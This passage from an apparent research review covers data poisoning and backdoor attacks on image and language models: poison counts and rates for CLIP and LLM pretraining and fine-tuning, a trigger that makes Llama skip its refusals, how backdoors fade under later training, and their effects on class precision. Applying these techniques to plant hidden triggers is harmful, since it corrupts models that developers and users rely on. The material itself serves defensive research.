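| 125 | 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

Fifty poisoned images therefore usually fail to make the network misclassify an image of a dog that it otherwise reliably recognises, even though this attacker knows the training data, the network design and the training procedure. Xu and colleagues note that the attack succeeds far less often when the attacker has to prepare the poison on a different model. Their method for predicting which targets would be hard to attack did not work on TinyImageNet, where each class has only 500 training images.

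### Models that learn from images and captions

The lowest poison rates in image classification come from attacks on models that learn from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. The best known of these models is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP trains one network for images and another for text so that an image and its caption get similar features, while mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. To classify a photograph, the user compares its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. Developers gather the training pairs from the web, mostly without human review.

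In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained models of this kind on datasets of 3 million and 15 million pairs. To attack one image, they added copies of it with captions that described a different class. Three such pairs among 3 million made the model assign the image to that class, out of 1,000 possible classes, in 40% of cases. Fifteen pairs among 15 million succeeded in 20% of cases.

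The result is less surprising than the poisoning rate of 0.0001% (three pairs in 3 million) makes it seem, because the poisoned pairs contain the image that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. Over 30 epochs, the model trains on that image 90 times, always with a wrong caption. In the feature-collision attacks, the target was never in the training set. Shafahi and colleagues had described adding the target with a false label as the straightforward version of the attack, which works through overfitting. The experiment mostly measures how readily the model memorises one image, and the other 3 million pairs contain little that would correct it.

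Captions make the attack harder because the model can fit a wrong pair by moving either the image's features or the caption's features towards the other. Carlini and Terzis used many different captions for the same image, so that moving the image's features was the easier solution. This probably also limits the damage to the rest of the class, since moving the text features for "basketball" could have changed every photograph's similarity to "basketball".

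To plant a backdoor, the researchers put a small patch, covering about 0.5% of the picture, on a variety of images and gave them captions from a chosen class. With 300 of these among 3 million training pairs (0.01%), the model assigned test images with the patch to that class about half the time. The same 300 pairs had a similar effect in training sets as small as 50,000 pairs, and larger models were easier to backdoor.

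None of the poisoned models had significantly lower overall accuracy on ordinary images. This is good evidence that the attack did no widespread damage. It doesn't rule out a large fall in one class's precision, though there is no sign that one happened. ImageNet's usual test set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes. Suppose a model gets 17% of them right, which is typical after training on only a few million pairs, and poison makes it classify 500 more random images as "banana". Overall accuracy falls by less than 0.2 percentage points, because the model was already getting most of those images wrong. But the precision of "banana" can then be at most 9%, because at most 50 of the images classified as "banana" are correct and about 500 are wrong.

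In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) repeated both attacks on the 2.3 million pairs they could still download from the smaller dataset. At a poison rate of 0.01%, or about 230 pairs, the single-image attack and the patch both succeeded 100% of the time with the type of image network Carlini and Terzis had used. Other triggers, such as a photo filter or slight warping, needed more poisoned pairs. At a rate of 0.1%, they worked on 67% to 98% of images with that network, but some worked on less than 15% with a different type of network.

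Huang and colleagues also found that the poisoned pairs were easy to detect. Very few clean training images resemble them, which helps a small amount of poison work but also leaves the poisoned pairs in sparse regions of feature space. Removing the most isolated 10% of pairs and retraining cut the attack's success rate to below 1% for most triggers, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

An attacker can poison the text instead of the images. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote captions that fit the wrong class more naturally. They report success rates of up to 95.83% on single images, which 23 successes out of 24 would give. When they planted a trigger phrase in the text, up to 98.68% of searches containing it returned an image of the attacker's class as the first result.

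These rates may not carry over to other uses of the same model. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) reproduced five attacks on CLIP and tested each poisoned model in several applications. Three of the attacks, including the one by Carlini and Terzis, succeeded almost every time when the application classified images by their features, but only 0.01% of the time in searches that match images with text. The reproduced attack of Yao and colleagues had only weak effects in these applications. This may be partly because Yao and colleagues designed it for a model's initial training, whereas Xiang and colleagues started from OpenAI's trained model.

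### From attack success to class precision

The same formula gives the effect of a single-image attack and of a backdoor on precision. Suppose that over some period a model assigns N inputs to a class, with precision P, and the attack then makes it wrongly assign x more. The new precision is

P′ = P · N / (N + x).

If the attack changes the answer on one image and that image arrives once, x is 1 and precision barely moves, as in the earlier example. But x counts every arrival, including repeats of the same image. If people upload the same misclassified picture 500 times, x is 500, and the precision of a class with an N of 999 drops from 90% to 60%. New pictures of the same subject could have a similar effect, as with the 16 photographs of one dog. A face-recognition system that consistently mistakes one employee for another makes a new error each time that employee walks past the camera.

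For a backdoor, x is the number of triggered inputs from outside the class times the attack success rate. The table below uses the rare and common classes from the earlier example, to which the model assigns 999 and 9,090 of 100,000 ordinary inputs. The triggered inputs are in addition to these 100,000, and the success rate is 50%, as in the experiment with 300 poisoned pairs.

| Trigger | Triggered inputs | Extra wrong assignments | Precision if the target is the rare class | Precision if the target is the common class |
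|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90.1% | 99.0% |
| Rare | 10 | 5 | 89.6% | 99.0% |
| Common | 2,000 | 1,000 | 45.0% | 89.2% |

Precision halves when the model wrongly assigns as many triggered inputs to the class as it normally assigns inputs of any kind. At a 50% success rate, that takes about 2,000 triggered inputs for the rare class and about 18,000 for the common one.

In this calculation, the number of poisoned examples affects precision on triggered inputs only through the success rate. Once that rate is close to 100%, adding more poison makes no further difference, and the damage depends on how often the trigger appears. An artificial patch that nobody else uses appears only when the attacker sends it. A trigger that is common in ordinary photographs, such as a popular logo, would reach far more inputs, but the attacker would probably need more poison to make it work, because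 clean training images would also contain the logo, with correct labels.

Huang and colleagues found what may be a natural trigger in the dataset they used. Near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, make up 798 of the image-caption pairs, or about 0.03%. The researchers searched for a pattern that would reproduce the cake's effect on a model and pasted it onto ImageNet test images. It worked on 92% of the images with their own model and on 99% with a publicly released one. Because they searched for a pattern that works, these rates may be much higher than those for an ordinary photograph of a cake. The rates also don't measure how often similar patterns appear in other photographs, which would determine the pattern's effect on precision.

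## Experiments on whether the count or the share of poison matters

A backdoor affects a class's precision only if it works, so it matters how much poison an attacker needs to plant one. Souly and colleagues note that earlier research on poisoning pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. In a text of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is about 155,000 documents of the length Souly's team used, which is more than most attackers could plant. If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents instead, the attack gets easier as training sets grow, because a bigger collection of web pages offers more places to plant them.

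### 250 documents in models of four sizes

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether the count or the share of poisoned documents matters. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computation well, and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training text and ran every combination three times.

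Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. To test whether a model had learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, the researchers had it continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens that seem equally likely at each step, so it is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

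With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents, so its threshold lies between 100 and 250, but the experiment tested no counts in that range. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents.

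In most of these comparisons, the larger models also trained on more data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset any weakening of the attack by the extra clean text. The runs on half and double the usual amount of text vary the clean data while keeping model size fixed, and the attack still worked about equally well. But these runs cover only a fourfold range of data, and only the two smaller models.

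The result makes sense because clean text, like clean images in the patch attacks, contains no examples that contradict the trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives a more formal explanation, based on how a simplified network learns its own features.

### Poison per batch and the number of training steps

To vary the mixture using less compute, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia-6.9B, an open language model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. The researchers varied the share of poison within a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth).

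For a given share of poison per batch, the success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly on how much clean text came in between. The total needed rose with the amount of poison per batch. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 examples, so about 500 poisoned ones can arrive in a single half-poisoned batch or across five batches that are each one-tenth poison. The second arrangement updates the model's parameters five times instead of once, and each new update is based on the errors that remain.

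That is the reasoning behind the researchers' hypothesis about successive training steps. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation either, because the model needed slightly fewer steps when the batches contained more poisoned examples. Adding more poisoned examples to the same batch seems to help the attack, but less than putting them in a separate batch would.

In another test, they started from three snapshots of Pythia's original training, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches. They then trained each snapshot on batches made entirely of poison. With the learning rate held equal, all three reached a high success rate after four batches, and the amount of clean text a model had already been trained on made no visible difference. However, those four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250.

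### Fine-tuning and the learning rate

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success rate, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For every poisoned example, the training set also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions, so the experiment didn't test the effect of adding more of these refusals.

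The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula to these results in which the required number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. By this formula, 80% success requires 32 to 37 poisoned examples, with only about five more needed at 100,000 training examples than at 1,000. These counts are well below the observed ones, so the formula is a better guide to how the required number grows than to the number itself.

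The learning rate had a much larger effect than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 training examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered, and spreading the poisoned examples evenly worked best. When they all came at the end, 100 poisoned examples were enough at a constant learning rate, but the attack mostly failed if the learning rate shrank towards zero during training, as it often does in practice.

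### Fading under later training

A backdoor that works right after poisoning may not last. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on at least 1,700 more batches of clean text, the backdoor's success rate slowly declined, and how fast it declined depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which makes a backdoor last longest. In the Llama experiments, the success rate fell close to zero when they put all the poisoned examples first and then fine-tuned on 100,000 clean ones.

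Training that directly contradicts the backdoor works faster. After 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the poisoned GPT-3.5-Turbo switched language on fewer than 30% of triggered prompts, and similar training brought the Pythia model's rate close to zero.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports an experiment on a different kind of backdoor, with 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining text of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The trigger had no effect at all after the later training stages. Its success rate was already zero after the first of those stages, so that stage may have erased the backdoor, or the models may never have learned it.

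### Different tasks need different counts

Several researchers have since looked for the threshold in other settings. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports success rates for Pythia-410M, a much smaller model, at three poison counts with three runs each. Fifty documents gave success rates between 56% and 79%, 250 gave 100%, and 1,000 gave between 98% and 100%. Using more than 250 documents therefore did not raise the success rate. Since these figures come from one small model, they are better evidence of how success rises with the count than of whether the size of the training text matters.

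*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. The number of poisoned examples predicted whether a backdoor took hold, while their share of the training set showed no steady relationship with success. But the number needed was several times higher than 250. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the training set, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, yet their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold across the study, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiments, so the study is a weaker test of whether the share matters.

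Thresholds can also be much lower. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that 23 poisoned examples reliably backdoored a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and that 15 or fewer were enough for one with 7 billion. By contrast, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes triggers made of several strings that must all appear in the input. With ten strings, most runs failed to learn the rule even from 10,000 examples.

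| Experiment | Model or trigger | Poison count for a reliable backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | 7 billion parameters | 15 or fewer |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | 1.5 billion parameters | 23 |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50 to 90 |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Between 100 and 250 |
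| Xu, Xu and Zhu | 410 million parameters | More than 50, at most 250 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | About 750 to 1,000 |
| *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* | Ten strings that must all appear | More than 10,000 in most runs |

In several settings, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changes as clean data grows, but it differs by a factor of several hundred between tasks and also depends on the learning rate and the model. Whether 250 poisoned examples are dangerous therefore depends partly on what the model is supposed to learn from them.

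### When clean data strengthens the poison

In all these experiments, clean data either left the poison's effect unchanged or weakened it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where clean data strengthened the effect.

The simplest case is a small network that classifies MNIST digits. The researchers first trained it on correctly labelled digits to about 97% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 correctly labelled fives, sixes, eights and nines and 500 poisoned digits, which were zeros to fours with a small white patch in the bottom right corner and the label "7". They tested whether the patch would also make the network classify fives, sixes, eights and nines as sevens, although it had never seen those digits with the patch.

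The network classified only 9.8% of the patched test digits from these classes as sevens. When Clarke and colleagues added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched zeros through fours to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5%. The network classified at most 0.3% of the unpatched test digits from these classes as sevens. These are averages over 20 runs.

Longer training can't explain the rise, because every run took 1,500 steps. The network trained on each poisoned digit only about 8 times with the extra clean digits, compared with about 38 times without them. Extra data doesn't always raise the figure, which fell to 6.2% when the researchers instead added 9,000 more fives, sixes, eights and nines. They also gave half of the unpatched digits a white square in the other bottom corner, so that the network couldn't just learn that a white square means "7".

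The effect is more striking in language models. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no words. Earlier research had found that such lists can still pass a habit on to a second copy of the same model, which is called subliminal learning. But when the researchers fine-tuned a copy on only these 5,000 lists, it never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for anyone else.

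Here the extra clean data meant more training steps, so the researchers trained another copy on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps. It still gave no German answers. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers. Removing the names from every example also eliminated the effect, as did replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers.

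The effect also occurs without hidden signals in lists of numbers. In another experiment, the poison was 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, answered with names from an 1838 book that are now out of use. The clean examples were the same kind of request from other people, answered with names from the book that are still current. With 20,000 clean examples, the share of general questions from Michael that Qwen3-8B answered in a 19th-century manner rose from 8% to 72%. Another language model judged those answers leniently. When the researchers checked by hand 220 answers from a second model that the judge had marked as positive, they found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5% of them.

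### A minimum count, and too much dilution

Clean data can't make up for too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect on Qwen3-8B. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rate of German answers during training averaged 21% over three runs, and with 5,000 it averaged 87%.

Near that minimum, the poison also has to be dense enough within each batch. Clarke and colleagues trained on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists at five batch sizes. All nine runs at batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 failed, even though smaller batches mean more training steps. These batches held at most 0.32 poisoned lists on average. At 128, with 0.64 poisoned lists per batch, one of three runs partly succeeded. At 256, with 1.27 per batch, two of three runs reached 24% and the other reached 2%.

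Adding clean data to the same 500 poisoned lists similarly weakened the poison's effect. At a batch size of 128, runs with 25,000 or 50,000 clean lists peaked at between 10% and 24% German answers, while those with 200,000 reached 2% at most. Clean data also weakened the effect in the digit classifier with only 50 poisoned digits. Its error rate on patched digits fell from 13.0% to 9.3% as the number of clean digits rose from 5,000 to 9,000. Over that range, a batch held less than half a poisoned digit on average.

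However, poisoning can succeed with fewer than one poisoned example per batch. With 1,500 poisoned lists, success stayed between 42% and 62% even when 400,000 clean lists diluted them to an average of 0.48 per batch. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiments, each batch held a single example and at most one example in a thousand was poisoned in the largest training set, yet the backdoor worked. Those poisoned examples contained the German text itself, whereas a list of numbers carries a much fainter signal, which the model may lose if too many clean steps separate one poisoned list from the next.

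### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the strengthening with a regression that has two features, the task (such as continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both, so the poisoned examples alone can't determine which feature goes with the unwanted behaviour. Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which rules out the task.

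Let b_task and b_trig be the amounts of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task and to the trigger. On each of the n_p poisoned examples they should add up to 1. On each of the n_c clean examples the task's contribution should be zero. The model also pays a penalty for moving away from its original state, so it minimises

n_p(1 − b_task − b_trig)² + q·n_c·b_task² + a·b_task² + c·b_trig²

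Here q runs from 0, when the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned task, to 1, when they match it exactly. The constants a and c set how much the model must change to tie the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the task shapes the whole input while the trigger is only a name.

Write R for the part of the behaviour that remains unexplained, 1 − b_task − b_trig. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

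(a + q·n_c)·b_task = n_p·R and c·b_trig = n_p·R

The left-hand sides are therefore equal, which means that b_task = c·b_trig/(a + q·n_c) and R = c·b_trig/n_p. Since R, b_task and b_trig add up to 1, the amount attributed to the trigger, which Clarke and colleagues call L, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

They assume that an ordinary chat prompt can contain the trigger but not the training task, so L is the share of the behaviour that appears in chat. The table uses their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples and perfectly matching clean data (q = 1).

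| Clean examples | Poison rate | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 33% | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 4.8% | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean data, the network can link the poisoned behavior to the task 30 times more easily than to the trigger, so it links the behavior almost entirely to the task. With 100,000 clean examples, linking it to the task would mean getting all of those examples wrong, so the network links it to the trigger instead. If the clean data is unrelated to the task (q = 0), L stays at 0.03 regardless of the amount, which is consistent with the finding that general instructions could not replace the clean lists.

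The formula also produces a minimum count of poisoned examples, because even unlimited clean data can raise L only to 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.06 for 100. The similarity between the value of 0.76 and the 72% of German answers in the experiment is not evidence for the model, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration and L is not a rate of German answers.

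The digit classifier gives more direct support. When Clarke and colleagues left out the clean zeros to fours, the network classified 83.5% of *unpatched* zeros to fours as sevens. It had learned to associate the shapes of the digits with that label, as the regression would predict. Including the clean digits removed that error.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a related regression and finds that a larger share of poison strengthens the learned response to a weak trigger but can reduce the response to a strong one.

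Several results don't fit the simple formula. Adding matching clean data never lowers L, so the formula can't reproduce the decline when poison becomes too sparse in the batches. It also predicts that poison alone will do almost nothing in any quantity, yet another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data. And the formula doesn't account for the training algorithm, although the number-list backdoor never appeared in Gemma-3-4b-it when the researchers used the plain gradient steps described earlier instead of AdamW, a common method that adapts the size of each parameter's steps. Clarke and colleagues call the formula a simplified hypothesis, which seems right.

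### Why these counts don't carry over to class precision

The number of wrong labels needed to ruin a class's precision can grow with the class, as it does for the idealised learner described earlier, so 250 mislabelled photographs may be too few in a large dataset. New clean data rarely contains the trigger, but it adds correctly labelled members of each ordinary class.

The language models in these experiments also write free text, so most of the results involve no classes whose precision could be measured. The nearest equivalent is the model's behavior without the trigger, where the attacks look harmless. Poisoning didn't change Pythia's clean accuracy, meaning that the model didn't switch language on prompts without a trigger, although it sometimes reacted to strings that resembled the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* likewise reports that accuracy and recall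 on clean inputs hardly changed with the poison count.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) comes closer to measuring precision. It reports that backdoors in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, succeeded at least 96.7% of the time, while accuracy and macro-F1 on clean images often stayed near their original levels. F1 combines a class's precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages F1 over all classes. This is fairly good evidence against widespread damage, but an average over ten classes can hide a problem in one. If a class has 90% recall and its precision drops from 90% to 80%, its F1 falls by about five points and macro-F1 by only half a point.

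Ordinary inputs are most at risk when the behaviour isn't closely tied to the trigger, and in that case the share of poison does matter. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, 31 of 36 successful backdoors almost never activated on inputs without the trigger when poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did.

The digit classifier's precision shows the same thing. MNIST's test set has about 5,100 zeros to fours and 1,000 sevens. If the network calls 83.5% of those zeros to fours "7", the precision of "7" on unpatched digits can be at most about 19%. The 83.5% rate occurred when every zero to four in the fine-tuning set had a false label, so it doesn't show the effect of a few bad examples among many good ones. With 9,000 correctly labelled zeros to fours in the set, precision could be as high as 97%, assuming the network recognises every seven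 and the 0.3% error rate applies to all other digits. The clean digits that made the hidden trigger six times as effective would then also have restored almost all the lost precision on unpatched digits.

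## Experiments that leave out or select training examples

Leaving out genuine training examples can lower a model's recall or precision on a class, even when the training set contains no false examples, as when Koh and Liang removed 20 children from their hospital data. Leaving examples out also shows how much a model depends on them.

### Measuring memorisation and influence

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define that dependence as a difference between two probabilities. For a training example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ,

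memorisation of i = P(a model trained on all the data labels xᵢ as yᵢ) − P(a model trained on all the data except i labels xᵢ as yᵢ)

Influence, in their version, is the same difference measured on a test input x′ with true label y′:

influence of i on x′ = P(a model trained on all the data labels x′ as y′) − P(a model trained on all the data except i labels x′ as y′)

The probabilities are taken over the random parts of training, such as the starting parameters. Suppose the network classifies an unusual photograph of a bee as "bee" in 95% of the training runs that include the photograph and in 15% of those that don't. Its memorisation score is then 0.8. A typical photograph of a bee would score close to zero, because the network can learn to classify it correctly from the other bees in the training set. The images that score close to one are atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

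Feldman and Zhang trained each model on a random 70% of the data, because retraining without each of 50,000 examples in turn would take millions of training runs. Each example is in about 70% of these subsets and missing from the rest, so the same models provide a comparison for every example. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each ImageNet estimate therefore compares about 1,400 models trained on the image with about 600 trained without it, and chance typically shifts the estimate by no more than two or three hundredths.

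These estimates apply to training sets 70% the size of the full dataset. Such sets contain fewer similar images that could make up for a missing one, so an image's influence in the full dataset may be somewhat smaller.

### Removing memorised and influential images

About 32% of ImageNet's training images, roughly 410,000, had a memorisation of at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang removed them all, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number of images at random. The memorised images therefore contribute more to test accuracy than average ones, even though some are mislabelled. Most images in a random selection are easy, and the model loses little without them. Because so many images were removed at once, the result doesn't show that a few examples matter.

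Feldman and Zhang report accuracy, which equals the average of the class precisions if each class is weighted by how often the model predicts it. Both are then the number of correct answers divided by the number of all answers. Removing the memorised images therefore lowered this weighted average by 3.4 points too, though precision may have fallen much more in some classes than in others.

To find single examples that matter, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class, where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had that much influence. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 pairs, involving 8.88% of the test images. MNIST, with its very similar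 digits and thousands of examples per class, had only 35 pairs.

Removing all the influential training images from CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 images or 2% of the training set, lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of that loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Models trained on a random 70% of the images reached 72.3%, so leaving out a random 30% lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, not much more than the 2.6 points lost by leaving out the influential images.

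The comparison overstates the effect of the chosen images, though, because Feldman and Zhang selected them for their influence on the same test images they used to measure the loss. The loss would probably be smaller on new test images. Some of the influence also comes from how the data was collected. When a training image's influence on a test image was above 0.4, the two were almost always near-copies or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the pairs had less influence, and their images looked alike but mostly didn't come from the same series.

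Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needs much less computation. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features, and retrained only the last layer on each random subset. With this method, only 38 training images had a memorisation of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network each time, probably because the network had already learned its features from all the images, including those left out of the subsets. Someone who deletes a bad example from a dataset and then retrains only the last layer may therefore leave most of the example's effect in place.

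### From one test image to a whole class

Each ImageNet class has 50 test images, so a training example with an influence of 0.15 on one of them changes the class's recall by 0.15/50, or 0.3 percentage points. An influence of 1, where the model always gets the test image right with the training example and always wrong without it, changes recall by only two points. On average, each class has about one and a half test images that a particular training image influences by at least 0.15.

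Precision changes even less. The model now assigns the test image to some other class in an additional 15% of training runs. Suppose the model assigns 50 images to that other class and is right about 40 of them. An average of 0.15 extra wrong assignments lowers that class's precision from 80.0% to 79.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a test set of this size.

However, Feldman and Zhang counted only pairs in which both images belong to the same class and the training image helps the model classify the other correctly. Their count leaves out cases in which, for example, a training photograph of a wolf makes a model call a husky a wolf, which lowers the precision of "wolf". The count is therefore more informative about recall than about precision.

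### How many removals change one prediction

Few test images depend this much on one training image, but many depend on a few dozen. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, estimated how many CIFAR-10 training images someone would have to remove to make a model misclassify a particular test image. Trying every possible set of images is impossible, so they first built a simple formula for each test image that predicts the result of training:

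predicted margin = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over all training images i in the subset

The margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. Each θᵢ is the amount that training image i adds to the margin. To find the θᵢ values, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, recorded the margins, and fitted the formula with a penalty that pushes unimportant values to zero. Although the formula is only a sum, its predictions for new random halves had a correlation of more than 0.99 with the average margins of networks trained on those halves.

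The formula suggests first removing the training images with the largest positive weights, which are usually similar-looking images from the test image's own class. For each of 300 random test images, Ilyas and colleagues removed the top 10, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on, and retrained the network each time. They used the results to estimate how many removals would bring the average margin down to zero, and added 20% to be safe. For over 90% of the test images, networks retrained without this final set misclassified the image on average.

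For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images (0.08% of the training set) was enough. For half of them, it took up to about 200 or 250 (Ilyas and colleagues give both figures). These numbers are upper limits, since a better search might find smaller sets. They also depend heavily on choosing the right images. Where Ilyas and colleagues' method needed 40 removals, the best alternative they tried needed over 600.

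Changing a prediction takes far fewer training images when they are mislabelled than when they are removed. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 training images was enough. Mislabelling an image takes away evidence for the correct class, as removal does, and also adds evidence for a wrong class.

Those 35 images are 0.07% of the training set, but each test image requires its own set of 35, as in Koh and Liang's attacks on single images. A CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so misclassifying the target alone lowers recall by 0.1 percentage points. The same false labels probably also cause errors on other test images that resemble the target, as in the attacks on groups described earlier, but an experiment with one target at a time doesn't measure that.

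Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, study the same question for text, using influence functions instead of hundreds of thousands of training runs. They add up the estimated effects of individual training examples, starting with the largest, until the total is enough to change the prediction. They then update the model as if those examples were gone, recalculate the effects, and look for a smaller set within the first one. They check the result by retraining without the selected examples.

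The models are logistic regressions that take either word counts or features from BERT, a pretrained language model, as input. The table shows the results with BERT features. The percentages are shares of all test examples, and the average set size covers only the cases where the search found a set.

| Task | Search found a set | Retraining changed the prediction | Average size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
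| Film reviews, positive or negative | 79% | 72% | 303 |
| Tweets, positive or negative | 90% | 68% | 569 |
| Joy or sadness | 83% | 71% | 327 |
| Hate speech | 53% | 44% | 239 |
| Essays, top tenth or not | 9% | 8% | 135 |

The low figure for essays may be related to class size. Nine tenths of the training essays belong to one class, so most test essays probably have no small set of training examples whose removal would change the prediction. With word counts as input, the search found such a set for 12% of essays and 78% of film reviews. The search can miss sets that exist, because influence functions only approximate the effect of removing examples.

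Some predictions depended on very few examples even when the model was confident. In one case, the model had classified a positive film review as negative, and removing one genuine negative review from the training set corrected the prediction. Both reviews mention sex and drugs but otherwise have little in common.

These results come from linear models, and Yang and colleagues leave deep networks to later research. The experiments on CIFAR-10, which took much more computation, are better evidence about deep networks.

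### Very small samples

The removals described so far were deliberate, but random sampling can have a similar effect if it keeps only a small part of the data. In a dataset of a million examples, a subpopulation that makes up one in 10,000 has 100 examples. A 1% random sample contains one of these on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Sampling rate | Expected members of the group in the sample | Chance of none | Chance of exactly one |
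|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 90% | 9% |
| 1% | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 3% | 3 | 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.003% | 0.03% |

A 1% sample still has 10,000 examples, and common classes will hardly be affected. But a rare class can consist mostly of rare groups. Suppose a class has ten groups of 100 members each, and the model recognises a group only if it has trained on at least one member. A 1% sample then misses three or four of the groups on average, so the class's recall averages about 63%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points between samples. Two teams that draw their samples in the same way could easily get recalls of 50% and 80% because of about three training examples.

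The missing groups also affect the precision of other classes. Suppose the model classifies a million new inputs with the same mixture of groups, and assigns all 100 members of one missing group to a class that would otherwise have received 1,000 inputs, 900 of them correctly. The precision of that class drops from 90% to 82%, while overall accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points.

Real models usually do better than this. They can often classify a group they have never seen because it resembles one they have seen. The calculation shows the worst case, in which nothing else in the data helps.

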